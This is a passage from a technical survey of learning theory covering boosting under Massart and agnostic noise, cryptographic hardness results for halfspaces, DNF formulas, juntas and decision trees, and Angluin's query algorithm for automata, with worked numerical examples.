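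Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, found that boosting gets an error close to η instead. Their weak learner has an advantage γ over guessing on any Massart distribution with flip rates below 1/2 − α, for some small α. But reweighting can push flip rates outside this range. Suppose an instance has a flip rate of 20% and the vote so far favours its true label. If the booster divides the weight of the correctly labelled copies by five, their total weight falls from 80 to 16, while the wrongly labelled copies keep a weight of 20. More than half of the instance's weight is then on the wrong label, so the weak learner's guarantee no longer applies.

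The booster therefore withholds every instance on which the vote is too one-sided, whatever the instance's label. For η = 0.2 and very small α, it withholds an instance once the correctly labelled copies would lose more than about three quarters of their weight. It also checks the vote's error on the withheld instances. If that error exceeds η by more than a set tolerance, the vote is overconfident on those instances, so the booster moves the vote on them back towards zero and uses them again. After on the order of log²(1/η)/γ² calls to the weak learner, the error is at most η(1 + O(α)).

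The matching lower bound shows that if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the α term, even when OPT is far below η. Kalai and Servedio's theorem does not settle that case because it concerns random noise, where every label is flipped with probability η and OPT therefore equals η.

Diakonikolas and colleagues again use biased pseudorandom targets, this time with a fraction of positives slightly above η. Only a tiny random fraction of the negatives is noisy, and each of those labels is flipped with probability η. As before, the weak learner answers with the more common label wherever it can, so the booster must give the positives more weight.

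With η = 0.1, positives make up about 10% of the instances. To balance the labels, the booster has to cut the weight of examples labeled negative to about one ninth. A noisy negative is correctly labeled negative 90% of the time and wrongly labeled positive 10% of the time. Reweighting cuts the 90% to about 10%, so about half of the noisy negatives' labels, by weight, are now wrong, which is more noise than the weak learner has to tolerate. If the booster reweights less, the constant answer still has an advantage over random guessing. The booster cannot leave out the noisy negatives because it cannot efficiently distinguish them from the other instances.

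This theorem applies only to boosters, so a learner designed for a particular class might still do better. For halfspaces, the best known efficient algorithms also reach an error of about η. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) showed that these algorithms are nearly optimal if learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a common secret from random ones, takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time learner can get its error below some constant times η, whatever form its hypotheses take.

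The proof converts LWE samples into labelled examples. If the samples contain a secret, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise. If the samples are random, the labels are almost independent of the instances. A learner with a small error could tell the two cases apart. The result holds even when OPT is almost as small as one over a polynomial in the dimension N. It could not hold for much smaller values, because when OPT is far below ε/N, a sample of about N/ε examples will probably contain no wrong labels, and the learner can output any halfspace that fits it.

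### Agnostic boosting

Agnostic learning makes no assumptions about the labels, so there may be no target function. The learner's error must be within ε of OPT, the error of the best rule in the class.

The definition of a weak learner needs care here, because if even the best rule is barely better than guessing, one cannot ask for a fixed advantage. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, use a definition in terms of correlation, which is 1 minus twice the error. Guessing has correlation 0 and a perfect rule has correlation 1. On every distribution, an agnostic weak learner must return a hypothesis w with

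cor(w) ≥ γ₀ · cor(best rule in the class) − ε₀.

Suppose γ₀ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01. If the best rule has an error of 10%, its correlation is 0.8, so w must have a correlation of at least 0.07, which means an error of at most 46.5%. If the best rule has an error of 45%, w is only guaranteed to do no worse than guessing.

Boosting can reach an error of OPT + ε from such a weak learner. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) did this for arbitrary distributions with a modified branching-program booster. Boosting reaches OPT in the agnostic model, the hardest noise model, but only η under Massart noise, because the agnostic weak learner has a much stronger guarantee. In the earlier example with 8% positives and 10% noise, the booster can reweight the examples so that half of the observed labels are 1. A constant hypothesis then has correlation 0, while the target agrees with 71% of the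 labels and has correlation 0.43. If ε₀ is small enough, the weak learner has to return an informative hypothesis.

Agnostic boosting needs more data than boosting with correct labels. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) proved that in the worst case the number of examples must be on the order of

d/(γ₀²ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the weak learner's hypotheses. With correct labels, the last factor is ε instead of ε². For d = 10, γ₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 10 million examples instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The same work gave an algorithm that nearly matches the bound and accepts any weak learner with γ₀ > ε₀, but it calls the weak learner a number of times exponential in the sample size.

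In January 2026, da Cunha and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial number of calls with essentially the same number of examples. When OPT is no larger than about ε, their algorithm needs only about as many examples as boosting with correct labels. Its running time is polynomial only if one treats the weak learner's parameters as fixed. If the weak learner needs m₀ examples per call, the bound on the number of calls for a sample of size n is on the order of n^(m₀+3), or 10¹⁵⁹ for m₀ = 50 and n = 1,000.

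Boosters that are efficient in every parameter need more data. Ignoring the dependence on d, Kalai and Kanade's 2009 algorithm uses about 1/(γ₀⁴ε⁴) examples, and Ghai and Singh's 2024 algorithm uses about 1/(γ₀³ε³). For the same γ₀ and ε, the first needs a trillion examples and the second a billion, compared with a lower bound of a million. Both also require ε₀ to shrink along with ε.

### Which classes have an agnostic weak learner

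These guarantees are useful only for classes that have an efficient agnostic weak learner. Classes with polynomially many rules have one, since the learner can test every rule on a sample. The 2008 paper gives an agnostic weak learner for parity functions, which output the XOR of an unknown subset of the bits. This learner works for every distribution, but it takes 2^O(n/log n) time, which is only slightly better than exponential.

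Halfspaces are easy to learn when the labels are correct, but they almost certainly have no efficient agnostic weak learner. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved that none exists if no efficient algorithm can approximate the shortest vectors in every high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points). Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner can beat guessing by one over a polynomial, even if it can output any kind of hypothesis and some halfspace is right on nearly all examples. When a halfspace is that accurate, the best correlation is close to 1, so an agnostic weak learner would have to achieve a correlation of at least about γ₀ − ε₀. The theorem rules this out unless γ₀ − ε₀ is smaller than one over every polynomial.

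The hard examples lie in thin parallel layers, evenly spaced along a secret direction. Positive examples occupy one set of layers, and negative examples occupy the layers halfway between. Anyone who knows the direction can label nearly all of them with a polynomial that changes sign from one layer to the next. Both kinds of example look like draws from the same Gaussian distribution to an efficient algorithm that isn't given the direction, so the labels look like coin flips. An efficient algorithm that could tell the two kinds apart would solve a continuous version of LWE and hence the lattice problems.

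Tiegel converts polynomials to halfspaces with the standard trick of treating every product of at most ℓ variables as a separate feature. A polynomial of degree ℓ is then a weighted sum of features, and its sign is a halfspace. The dimension of this halfspace is the number of features, which is at most about n^ℓ for n variables. Tiegel keeps n only slightly larger than the logarithm of the dimension, so a running time exponential in n is still more than polynomial in the dimension.

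Knowing the distribution helps only to a limited extent. If the instances follow a standard Gaussian distribution in M dimensions, a known algorithm reaches OPT + ε in time M^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for any fixed ε. Tiegel showed that the exponent has to grow almost this fast as ε shrinks. Kalai and Kanade's booster changes only the labels, not the distribution of instances, so here it needs a weak learner only for the Gaussian distribution. Tiegel's bound rules out an efficient weak learner that works for every inverse-polynomial ε₀ with γ₀ also at least inverse-polynomial, because the booster could use it to reach OPT + ε in time polynomial in 1/ε.

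Huang and Juba (2026) extended the hardness to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. Earlier proofs compared two parallel halfspaces, and the boundary of at least one had to miss the origin. If LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a halfspace through the origin with an error within 1/(log M)^(1/2 + c) of the best, for any c > 0. Polynomial-time algorithms can still achieve an error of a constant times OPT, the error of the best halfspace, so the hardness matters most when OPT is large.

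The difficulty of learning axis-aligned rectangles, which are sets defined by an upper and a lower limit on each coordinate, depends heavily on the noise model. Agnostic weak learning is hard even for a single rectangle. Under Massart noise, however, Diakonikolas and colleagues found an efficient weak learner for unions of any fixed number of rectangles. The weak learner searches for a rectangle that contains only negative instances, and their booster turns this weak learner into a learner with error η + ε.

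## Hardness for juntas, decision trees and DNF formulas from newer assumptions

Halfspaces are hard to learn only when some labels are wrong. With correct labels, the cryptographic proofs so far cover classes that can carry out RSA decryption on suitably prepared inputs. DNF formulas, decision trees and intersections of halfspaces seem too simple to do this. Kearns and Valiant's method turns encryptions of known messages into labelled examples of decryption. It can still apply to a simpler class if the cryptosystem is easier to decrypt.

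### Learning with errors and Regev's encryption

Anyone can recover a secret list of n numbers from n independent linear equations by Gaussian elimination. The task seems to become hard when every equation contains a small error. In learning with errors (LWE), all numbers are remainders modulo some q, and the secret is a list s = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each sample consists of a random list a and the number

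b = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error. The problem is to tell a batch of such samples from pairs in which b is random too. Oded Regev introduced it in 2005, together with an encryption scheme, in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. He proved that an efficient attack on the scheme would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice.

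Suppose n = 2, q = 17 and Alice's secret key is s = (3, 5). She publishes the first and last columns of this table.

| a | 3a₁ + 5a₂ mod 17 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 7) | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| (10, 3) | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| (5, 12) | 7 | 0 | 7 |

To encrypt one bit, Bob picks a random subset of the rows and adds them up. If the bit is 1, he also adds 8, which is q/2 rounded down, to the sum of the b's. For example, the first and third rows add up to u = (14, 4) and 13, which is the encryption of 0. With the same rows, 1 encrypts to (14, 4) and 4, because 13 + 8 = 21 leaves remainder 4 when divided by q = 17.

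Alice computes 3 × 14 + 5 × 4 = 62, which leaves remainder 11, and subtracts it from the last number of the ciphertext. She gets 2 in the first case and −7, which equals 10 modulo 17, in the second. The result is the sum of the errors in Bob's rows, plus 8 if the bit is 1. She reads the bit as 0 if the result is closer to 0 and as 1 if it is closer to 8, measuring distance around a 17-hour clock. This works as long as the errors add up to less than about q/4.

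The toy key is insecure, if only because four rows have just 16 subsets. In real keys, q is about n² and the number of rows is on the order of n log n.

### Decryption with an intersection of halfspaces

An intersection of halfspaces accepts an instance if the instance passes each of several weighted-sum tests. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning an intersection of even two halfspaces (Tiegel, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, 2026). *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2009) gave the first proof that larger intersections are hard for improper learners. The theorem covers intersections of N^ε halfspaces in N dimensions, for any fixed ε > 0, and holds if LWE has no polynomial-time attack.

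The learner sees the ciphertext in binary, and each bit makes a fixed contribution to the number that Alice computes. With s₁ = 3, the bits of u₁ that stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 contribute −3, −6, −12, −24 and −48. Reducing these modulo 17 gives −3, −6, −12, −7 and −14. The sum S of all contributions is then still correct modulo 17 and always lies between −78 and 16. For the two ciphertexts above, S is −15 for the encryption of 0 and −24 for the encryption of 1.

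A ciphertext decrypts to 0 when S is close to a multiple of 17, which happens in six short intervals. One of them runs from −21 to −14, and the test

(S + 17.5)² > 3.5²

rules it out. The value −24 passes this test and the five similar ones, so the ciphertext decrypts to 1. The value −15 fails. In general about n·log q intervals are enough, so decryption is an AND of that many quadratic tests.

Each quadratic test becomes a halfspace if the examples also list the products of pairs of input bits. Eve can compute these products from the ciphertext, just as she computed the repeated squares for RSA. She can also pad the examples with zeros to make the number of halfspaces an arbitrarily small power of the dimension.

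If attacks on LWE take exponential time, more padding reduces the number of halfspaces to slightly more than log N. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, padding can't reduce it further because it doesn't use the additional dimensions. Tiegel used those dimensions for higher-degree polynomials, without any cryptosystem, and reached slightly more than log log N halfspaces over the real numbers. That result assumes that lattice problems have no subexponential quantum algorithms.

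Klivans and Sherstov also found that their method cannot directly prove that DNF formulas are hard to learn, because decryption includes parity as a special case. For example, if 8 is added a few times modulo 17, the result is near 0 when the number of additions is even and near 8 when it is odd. Decryption therefore has to distinguish odd counts from even ones. A DNF formula for the parity of n bits needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, and no polynomial-size, constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute parity.

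### Random formulas that nobody can refute

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, took a different approach that uses no cryptosystem. A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of K literals. A random formula with many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, but proving this for a particular formula can be difficult. A refutation algorithm must label nearly all such random formulas unsatisfiable, and must never give that label to a formula that has a satisfying assignment.

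More clauses make refutation easier, and longer clauses make it harder. For clauses of length K ≥ 4, the best algorithms Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz knew of need about n^(K/2) clauses. They assume that for every power d there is some clause length K for which no efficient algorithm can refute random formulas with n^d clauses. With Nati Linial, they had earlier used a broader assumption about random constraints. Other researchers disproved that assumption about a year later, as Daniely (2015) recounts in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*.

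One can turn a formula into a learning problem by treating each clause as an instance and the unknown assignment as the target, which labels a clause 1 if the assignment satisfies it. If the formula is satisfiable, some target fits the whole sample, but so does a constant hypothesis, because every label is 1.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore group the clauses into bundles of q clauses with no variables in common. They label each bundle 0, meaning the assignment satisfies all its clauses. Then they replace about half the bundles with new random ones labelled 1, meaning the assignment violates at least one clause. These new labels are almost always right. For example, with three-literal clauses and q = 100, a given assignment satisfies every clause in a random bundle with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.

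If the original formula was satisfiable, some target function is consistent with the sample, which now contains both labels. If the formula was random, the labels are coin flips, and no learner can predict them. An efficient learner could therefore be used to tell the two cases apart and so refute random formulas.

The target outputs 1 if the assignment violates at least one of q clauses. A clause is violated when all its literals are false, so checking for a violation takes an AND of negated literals. The target is the OR of these q ANDs, which is a DNF formula with q terms. All the new labels must be correct at once, which requires q to grow faster than log n. The proof therefore shows hardness for DNF formulas with slightly more than log n terms.

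### Local pseudorandom generators and noisy parity

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, reduced the number of terms to any function that grows with n, however slowly. The number cannot be reduced to a constant, because the improper learner for three-term formulas extends to any fixed number of terms.

A local pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of n bits into nˢ bits, each of which depends on only k seed bits, where k is a constant. Daniely and Vardi use Oded Goldreich's design, in which a public random list specifies k seed positions for each output bit, and the same function P computes every output bit from the seed bits at its positions. They assume that for every s > 1 there are a k and a P for which no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the output from random bits.

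The seed determines the target function. An instance is a choice of k positions, and its label is the output bit that P computes from the seed bits at those positions. Daniely and Vardi encode each position as a block of n bits with a single 0 in that position. Suppose the seed is 1011 and P is the XOR of two bits (too simple to be secure). Position 2 is encoded as 1011 and position 3 as 1101, so the instance for these positions is 10111101. Bits 2 and 3 of the seed are 0 and 1, so the label is 0 XOR 1 = 1.

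A DNF formula can compute this label with one term for each pair of seed-bit values that makes P true. The term for "0, then 1" checks that the 0 in the first block is at a position where the seed has a 0, and that the 0 in the second block is at a position where the seed has a 1. To do this, it requires 1s in every other position, which means positions 1, 3 and 4 of the first block and position 2 of the second. The instance satisfies this term. A function of k bits needs at most 2ᵏ terms, and 2ᵏ is a constant.

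Daniely and Vardi also obtained a lower bound of n^(βk), for some constant β, on the time needed to learn an intersection of a fixed number k of halfspaces. For this they used a P that XORs some of the bits with the majority of the rest. A conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett implies that β can be 1/11, in which case learning an intersection of 110 halfspaces takes about n¹⁰ steps.

*Structured-Seed Local Pseudorandom Generators and Their Applications* (Applebaum, Bui and colleagues, 2025) derives the same DNF result from the assumed hardness of sparse noisy parity. In this problem, the secret is a string of n bits. Each equation gives the XOR of c of those bits, where c is a constant of at least 3, and a small fraction of the equations are wrong. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recover the secret from somewhat more than n such equations.

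An XOR of c bits is already local, but nobody knows how to generate rare random errors locally from a short random seed. Applebaum and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the positions of the errors in the seed. Suppose exactly one of a million equations is wrong. Its position is a cell in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so the seed can mark the row with 1,000 bits and the column with another 1,000. An equation is then wrong exactly when the AND of its row bit and its column bit is 1. The seed is no longer uniformly random, but the DNF proof still works.

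The assumptions behind these DNF results are closely related. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) explains that each output bit of a local generator is a constraint on the seed, so recovering the seed means solving a random constraint problem. If the predicate P is an XOR with occasional errors, the problem is sparse noisy parity. Applebaum and colleagues also mention later work based on ordinary noisy parity, where an equation can involve any number of secret bits. That work assumes that attacks take nearly exponential time, and its DNF formulas need more terms, though still fewer than any fixed power of n.

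These results extend to any class that can express DNF formulas, including finite automata and regular expressions, the search patterns used in text processing. For strings of four bits, the pattern 1(0|1)0(0|1) matches exactly those that satisfy "x₁ AND NOT x₃", where (0|1) matches either bit. A regular expression for the whole formula lists one such pattern per term as alternatives. Its length is proportional to n times the number of terms, so regular expressions are hard to learn even when their length grows only slightly faster than n.

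### Why decision trees were harder to reach

None of this applies to decision trees. Every small tree is a small DNF formula, but the reverse is not true, so trees could be easy to learn even if DNF formulas are hard. In Daniely and Vardi's proof, the DNF terms typically contain about half of the variables.

A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables. If it depends on κ of them, a decision tree that tests those κ variables can compute it with at most 2^κ leaves. A junta on log₂ N of N variables therefore has a tree with at most N leaves, so any hardness result for these juntas also holds for decision trees of that size.

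With 1,000 variables of which 10 matter, the counting bound shows that about 7,700 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. The obvious algorithm tries all 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10 variables and checks whether the labels are consistent with some function of each set. With N variables of which κ matter, this takes N^O(κ) steps, and nobody has found a substantially better method that works for every distribution. For decision trees with s leaves, a 1989 algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler takes N^O(log s) steps, so learning a tree with N leaves takes N^O(log N).

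Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proved in 2010 that juntas on about log N variables are hard to learn under two new assumptions, one about local generators and the other about finding a dense patch hidden in a random hypergraph. Many researchers still regarded the question as open under more common assumptions. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz listed decision trees first among the problems they could not resolve.

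In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026), Vardi proved that both classes are hard to learn, assuming only LWE. He developed the results with the help of AI tools, mainly GPT-6 Astra.

### Making decryption read only a few bits

Like Klivans and Sherstov, Vardi starts from Regev's scheme. Alice's decryption uses every number in the ciphertext, so it is not a junta. Vardi changes the examples so that someone with the key needs to read only a small part of each one.

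In the toy scheme, Eve does not know s₁, but it has only 17 possible values, so for the ciphertext with u = (14, 4) she can list 14v mod 17 for every v from 0 to 16, and do the same for 4v. The entry for v = 3 in the first table is 8, and the entry for v = 5 in the second is 3. They add up to 11, the number Alice subtracts. Each example now consists of 35 numbers: two tables of 17 and the last number of the ciphertext. Decryption uses only three of them, and their positions depend only on the key, so the positions are the same in every example.

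With longer tables, decryption reads fewer entries. A single table with one entry for each possible key (v₁, v₂) would have 17² = 289 entries, and decryption would read only the one for (3, 5). In general, Vardi splits the key into J blocks of t numbers each and makes a table with q^t entries for each block. Anyone can compute these tables from the ciphertext, but knowing which entries to use requires the key.

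Rounding saves more bits. Decryption only has to decide whether a number is closer to 0 or to q/2, so it tolerates a total shift of almost q/4, and the scheme's errors use less than q/8 of that. Vardi rounds every entry to one of at least 64J evenly spaced levels, so rounding the J + 1 numbers that decryption reads shifts the result by less than q/32. Each rounded number takes about log₂(64J) bits instead of log₂ q.

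The table gives the figures for n = 512 and q = n² = 2¹⁸.

| Block length t | Blocks J | Bits in each example | Bits that decryption reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tables | – | 9,234 | 9,234 |
| 1 | 512 | 2 × 10⁹ | 7,695 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3,598 |
| 4 | 128 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1,677 |

With examples this long, a learner may also request an enormous number of them, and the PAC guarantee assumes that every label is correct. Klivans and Sherstov allowed a tiny chance of error in each decryption, which is harmless with polynomially many examples. Vardi proves the stronger result that, for all but a minute fraction of keys, every ciphertext decrypts correctly, whichever rows Bob picks. The errors in those rows add up to at most the order of n^1.5·log n, which is less than q/8 = n²/8 once n is large.

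### From a junta learner to an attack on LWE

Suppose an attacker has an efficient learner for juntas. She receives a batch of pairs (a, b) and has to decide whether they are LWE samples or random. She uses the batch as a public key, encrypts random bits with it, expands the ciphertexts into tables and passes them to the learner with ε = δ = 0.1. She then encrypts one more random bit and answers "LWE" if the learner's hypothesis predicts it correctly.

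If the batch consists of LWE samples, the examples follow a junta. The learner succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and when it does, its hypothesis is right with probability at least 0.9. The attacker therefore answers "LWE" with probability at least 0.81, except on the rare bad keys.

If the batch is random, the ciphertexts reveal almost nothing about the bits. Vardi's keys have enough rows that the number of subsets is at least 2²ⁿ times the number of possible ciphertexts. The sum of a random subset is therefore almost uniform, and adding q/2 to a uniform number leaves it uniform. The attacker answers "LWE" with probability at most 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, no matter how many examples the learner used or how long it ran.

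The difference between the two cases is about 31 percentage points. Vardi's assumptions rule out any sufficiently fast attack with a difference of more than 10 percentage points.

### How much time the theorems rule out

The attack takes at least as long as writing out the tables. For n = 512, blocks of 18 numbers give examples with N ≈ 10¹⁰⁰ bits, of which decryption reads 330. Decryption is therefore a junta on fewer than log₂ N ≈ 332 variables. The attack is impractical at this size, but the theorem is about how the running time grows with n. Reducing the number of relevant bits to log N takes blocks of roughly √n numbers, so N is about 2^(√n·log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. A polynomial-time learner would give an attack that takes about that long, which is much less than exponential in n but much more than polynomial.

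Polynomial-time hardness of LWE, which was enough for Klivans and Sherstov, is therefore not enough here. Vardi uses two stronger assumptions. One is that no attack on LWE runs in time 2^O(n^β), for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1. The other is that no attack runs in time 2^o(n), so every attack takes essentially exponential time.

The sizes in the construction are related by

n ≈ κ·log N / (log κ · log log N),

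up to a constant factor. For κ = log N, this makes n about (log N/log log N)². Suppose that a learner for these juntas ran in time

N^o(log N/(log log N)²).

Writing N as 2^(log N) turns this into 2^o(n), which the stronger assumption rules out. The same bound holds for decision trees with N leaves. The exponent in the known algorithm is on the order of log N, so it differs from the exponent in the bound by a factor of (log log N)². For N = 2¹⁰²⁴, this factor is 100, ignoring constants.

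Much smaller juntas are already hard if we ask only whether they can be learned in polynomial time. In this table, logarithms are to base 2, and a junta on κ variables can be written as a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves.

| LWE has no attack in time | No polynomial-time learner once κ is |
|---|---|
| 2^O(n^0.51) | on the order of (log N)^0.96 · (log log N)² |
| 2^O(n^(2/3)) | on the order of (log N)^(1/2) · (log log N)² |
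| 2^O(n^(3/4)) | on the order of (log N)^(1/3) · (log log N)² |
| 2^o(n) | growing faster than log log N · log log log N |

All these thresholds eventually fall below log N, so the trees can have fewer leaves than any fixed power of N. Even the weakest assumption in the table rules out polynomial-time learning of trees with N leaves.

The theorems also cover DNF formulas with at most κ literals per term and 2^κ terms, because a junta can be written with one term for each accepted setting of its κ relevant variables. These are the first hardness results for polynomial-size DNF formulas based on LWE. The parity function that stopped Klivans and Sherstov is not an obstacle here because decryption now reads so few bits that a small formula can list all the cases.

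### Boosting on data labelled by a small tree

A weak learner for juntas might be right only slightly more than half the time. Vardi's attack would then barely distinguish the two cases, and his assumptions do not rule out attacks that weak. So the attacker first boosts the weak learner to 90% accuracy and then proceeds as before. If the weak learner's advantage is one over a polynomial in N, boosting multiplies the running time by another polynomial in N, which does not affect any of the bounds. Juntas and small trees are therefore hard even to learn weakly, although, as always with this argument, the weak learner might fail only on some reweighted version of the encrypted examples. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used boosting in the same way for DNF formulas.

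Suppose an analyst has 1,000 yes-or-no features and knows that a decision tree testing only 10 of them produced the labels. The 10 relevant features divide the instances into at most 1,024 groups, each with a single label. Under any weighting of the instances, the heaviest group has at least 1/1,024 of the weight. A rule that labels this group correctly, and gives all other instances whichever label has more weight among them, is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/2,048. AdaBoost could combine such rules to fit 7,700 examples within about 19 million rounds.

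A booster would therefore succeed if it had a weak learner that finds these rules. But the 10 relevant features are not known in advance, and there are 2.7 × 10²⁶ possible groups to search in every round. Vardi's theorem implies that the running time of any weak learner that works for all targets and distributions must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

In practice the analyst would use a fast weak learner, such as one that picks the best single feature. That learner can fail even on a tree with four leaves. If the label is x₁ XOR x₂ and the features are independent coin flips, each feature alone predicts the label correctly exactly half the time. Searching all pairs of features solves that problem, but under Vardi's assumptions, no polynomial-time learner, boosted or not, can keep its average accuracy on the encrypted tables above about 60% as n grows. AdaBoost might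 still fit the training data by chance, as it did with the RSA labels.

The hard decision trees have a key built into them, as the hard formulas for RSA do. A tree that describes loan defaults, for example, may well have features that are informative on their own at every stage, in which case boosting can work.

### Best algorithms and hardness results by class

The table compares the main results of this kind for improper learners that must handle every distribution. N is the number of variables.

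| Class | Best known algorithm | Ruled out | If |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of N^ε halfspaces | No polynomial-time algorithm, even for two halfspaces | Polynomial time | LWE has no polynomial-time attack |
| Intersections of a fixed number k of halfspaces | As above | Time below N^(βk), for some constant β | The XOR-and-majority local generator is secure |
| DNF formulas with slightly more than log N terms | 2^(N^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent | Polynomial time | Random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute |
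| DNF formulas with any growing number of terms | As above; polynomial time if the number is fixed | Polynomial time | Local generators exist, or sparse noisy parity is hard |
| Juntas on κ variables, for κ up to about log N | N^O(κ) | N^o(κ/(log κ · log log N)) | LWE has no 2^o(n)-time attack |
| Decision trees with N leaves | N^O(log N) | N^o(log N/(log log N)²) | LWE has no 2^o(n)-time attack |

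The bound for juntas also requires κ to be above the polynomial-time threshold for the same assumption.

### Open problems

The boundary between easy and hard is now known exactly for DNF formulas, under the local-generator assumption, but not for juntas. A junta on a fixed number of variables is learnable in polynomial time, and Vardi asks whether learning becomes hard as soon as that number is allowed to grow. No polynomial-time algorithm is known even for juntas on about log log N variables, or for trees whose number of leaves is a power of log N.

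The block tables keep this proof from covering smaller juntas. Each table has q^t entries, and the attack is fast enough to contradict the assumption only if q^t is 2^o(n). Since q = n², the block length t must be well below n/log n, which leaves more than log n blocks. Decryption has to read at least one entry from each block's table, and log n is at least as large as log log N. Each entry also takes several bits, which accounts for the extra factor of log log log N in the threshold. A proof for smaller juntas would need a different way to compress decryption.

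It is also unknown whether a stronger proof or a faster algorithm would close the gap of (log log N)² in the exponent for trees. Vardi's examples are far from typical bit strings, because all the entries in a table come from the same few numbers, so the proof does not settle whether juntas and decision trees are hard to learn from uniformly random examples.

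## When queries, known distributions or worked steps help the learner

The hardness proofs so far depend on two features of the PAC model. The learner sees only random labelled examples, which an attacker can produce from a public key, and it must succeed on every distribution, including distributions over encoded ciphertexts. In practice, a learner may be able to make membership queries, which ask for the label of an instance it chooses. It may know the distribution, or see the steps that lead to each label. Each of these advantages makes some, but not all, of the hard classes learnable.

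### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Membership queries let a learner find the relevant features of a junta quickly. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 features matter and that the learner has two instances with different labels. It takes the first instance, changes half of the features on which the two differ to match the second, and queries the result. The new instance has a different label from one of the original two and differs from it in about half as many features as before. The learner repeats this with the new pair, and within ten queries it has two instances with different labels that differ in a single feature, which must be relevant.

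According to Servedio, this approach learns juntas on κ of N variables in time polynomial in N and 2^κ. Queries therefore make it easy to learn juntas on log N variables, which Vardi proved hard to learn from examples. Vardi's attacker could not answer such queries, because if the learner changes one bit of a block table, the string no longer comes from any ciphertext, and its label depends on whether the key uses that entry.

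Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns finite automata, which are also hard to learn from examples alone. It uses membership queries and equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes an automaton and receives a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. The learner keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, where each entry is the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes that lead to the same state get the same label when followed by the same suffix, so prefixes with different rows lead to different states.

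Aparanji, in *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets*, uses the example of an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The learner could proceed as follows:

1. With only the empty suffix as a column, the target accepts the empty string and rejects a and b. The learner proposes two states. Either letter leads from the first to the second, where a leads back and b changes nothing. This automaton wrongly rejects bb.
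2. The learner adds the prefixes b and bb. So far a and b have the same row, but the target accepts aa and rejects ba, so they cannot lead to the same state. The learner adds the suffix a as a column, which separates them, and proposes three states. The new automaton wrongly accepts abb.
3. The learner adds the prefixes ab and abb. Now b and ab have the same row, but the target accepts bb and rejects abb. Adding the suffix b separates them.

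The table now has four different rows, one for each state of the target.

| Prefix | Nothing added | a added | b added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner finds where a letter leads from a state by appending it to the state's prefix and looking up the row of the resulting string. For example, the row of abb is 0, 1, 0, the same as the row of a, so the letter b leads from the state of ab to the state of a. The proposed automaton is now correct.

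Every wrong proposal leads to at least one new row, and there can't be more different rows than the target has states. The learner therefore makes at most m − 1 wrong proposals for a target with m states, and the running time is polynomial in m and the length of the longest counterexample.

A PAC learner can replace each equivalence query with a test on random examples. Any example that contradicts the proposal is a counterexample. If none does, the proposal is probably accurate enough. With four states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 44 examples per test are enough.

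The reverse replacement can fail. *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, by Blum, uses one-way functions to construct a class that is PAC learnable but hard to learn when an adversary chooses the order of the examples, even with membership queries. The instances that matter form a sequence in which a learner can use any instance to compute the labels of those after it, but not of those before it. A random sample of m instances usually includes one so early that only about 1/(m + 1) of the distribution comes before it. An adversary can present the sequence backwards, so that the learner has to guess each label.

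Angluin's algorithm does not break RSA, although Kearns and Valiant built RSA decryption into automata. Their automata read many copies of the input in a row. In the random examples all the copies agree, but a learner that can make queries can submit strings whose copies differ, to test each part of the hidden formula separately. A small automaton cannot reject such strings, because it would have to remember the whole first copy, which takes about 2ⁿ states for n bits. If the learner may query only strings that can occur as examples, automata become hard to learn again.

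### Why queries do not rescue Boolean formulas

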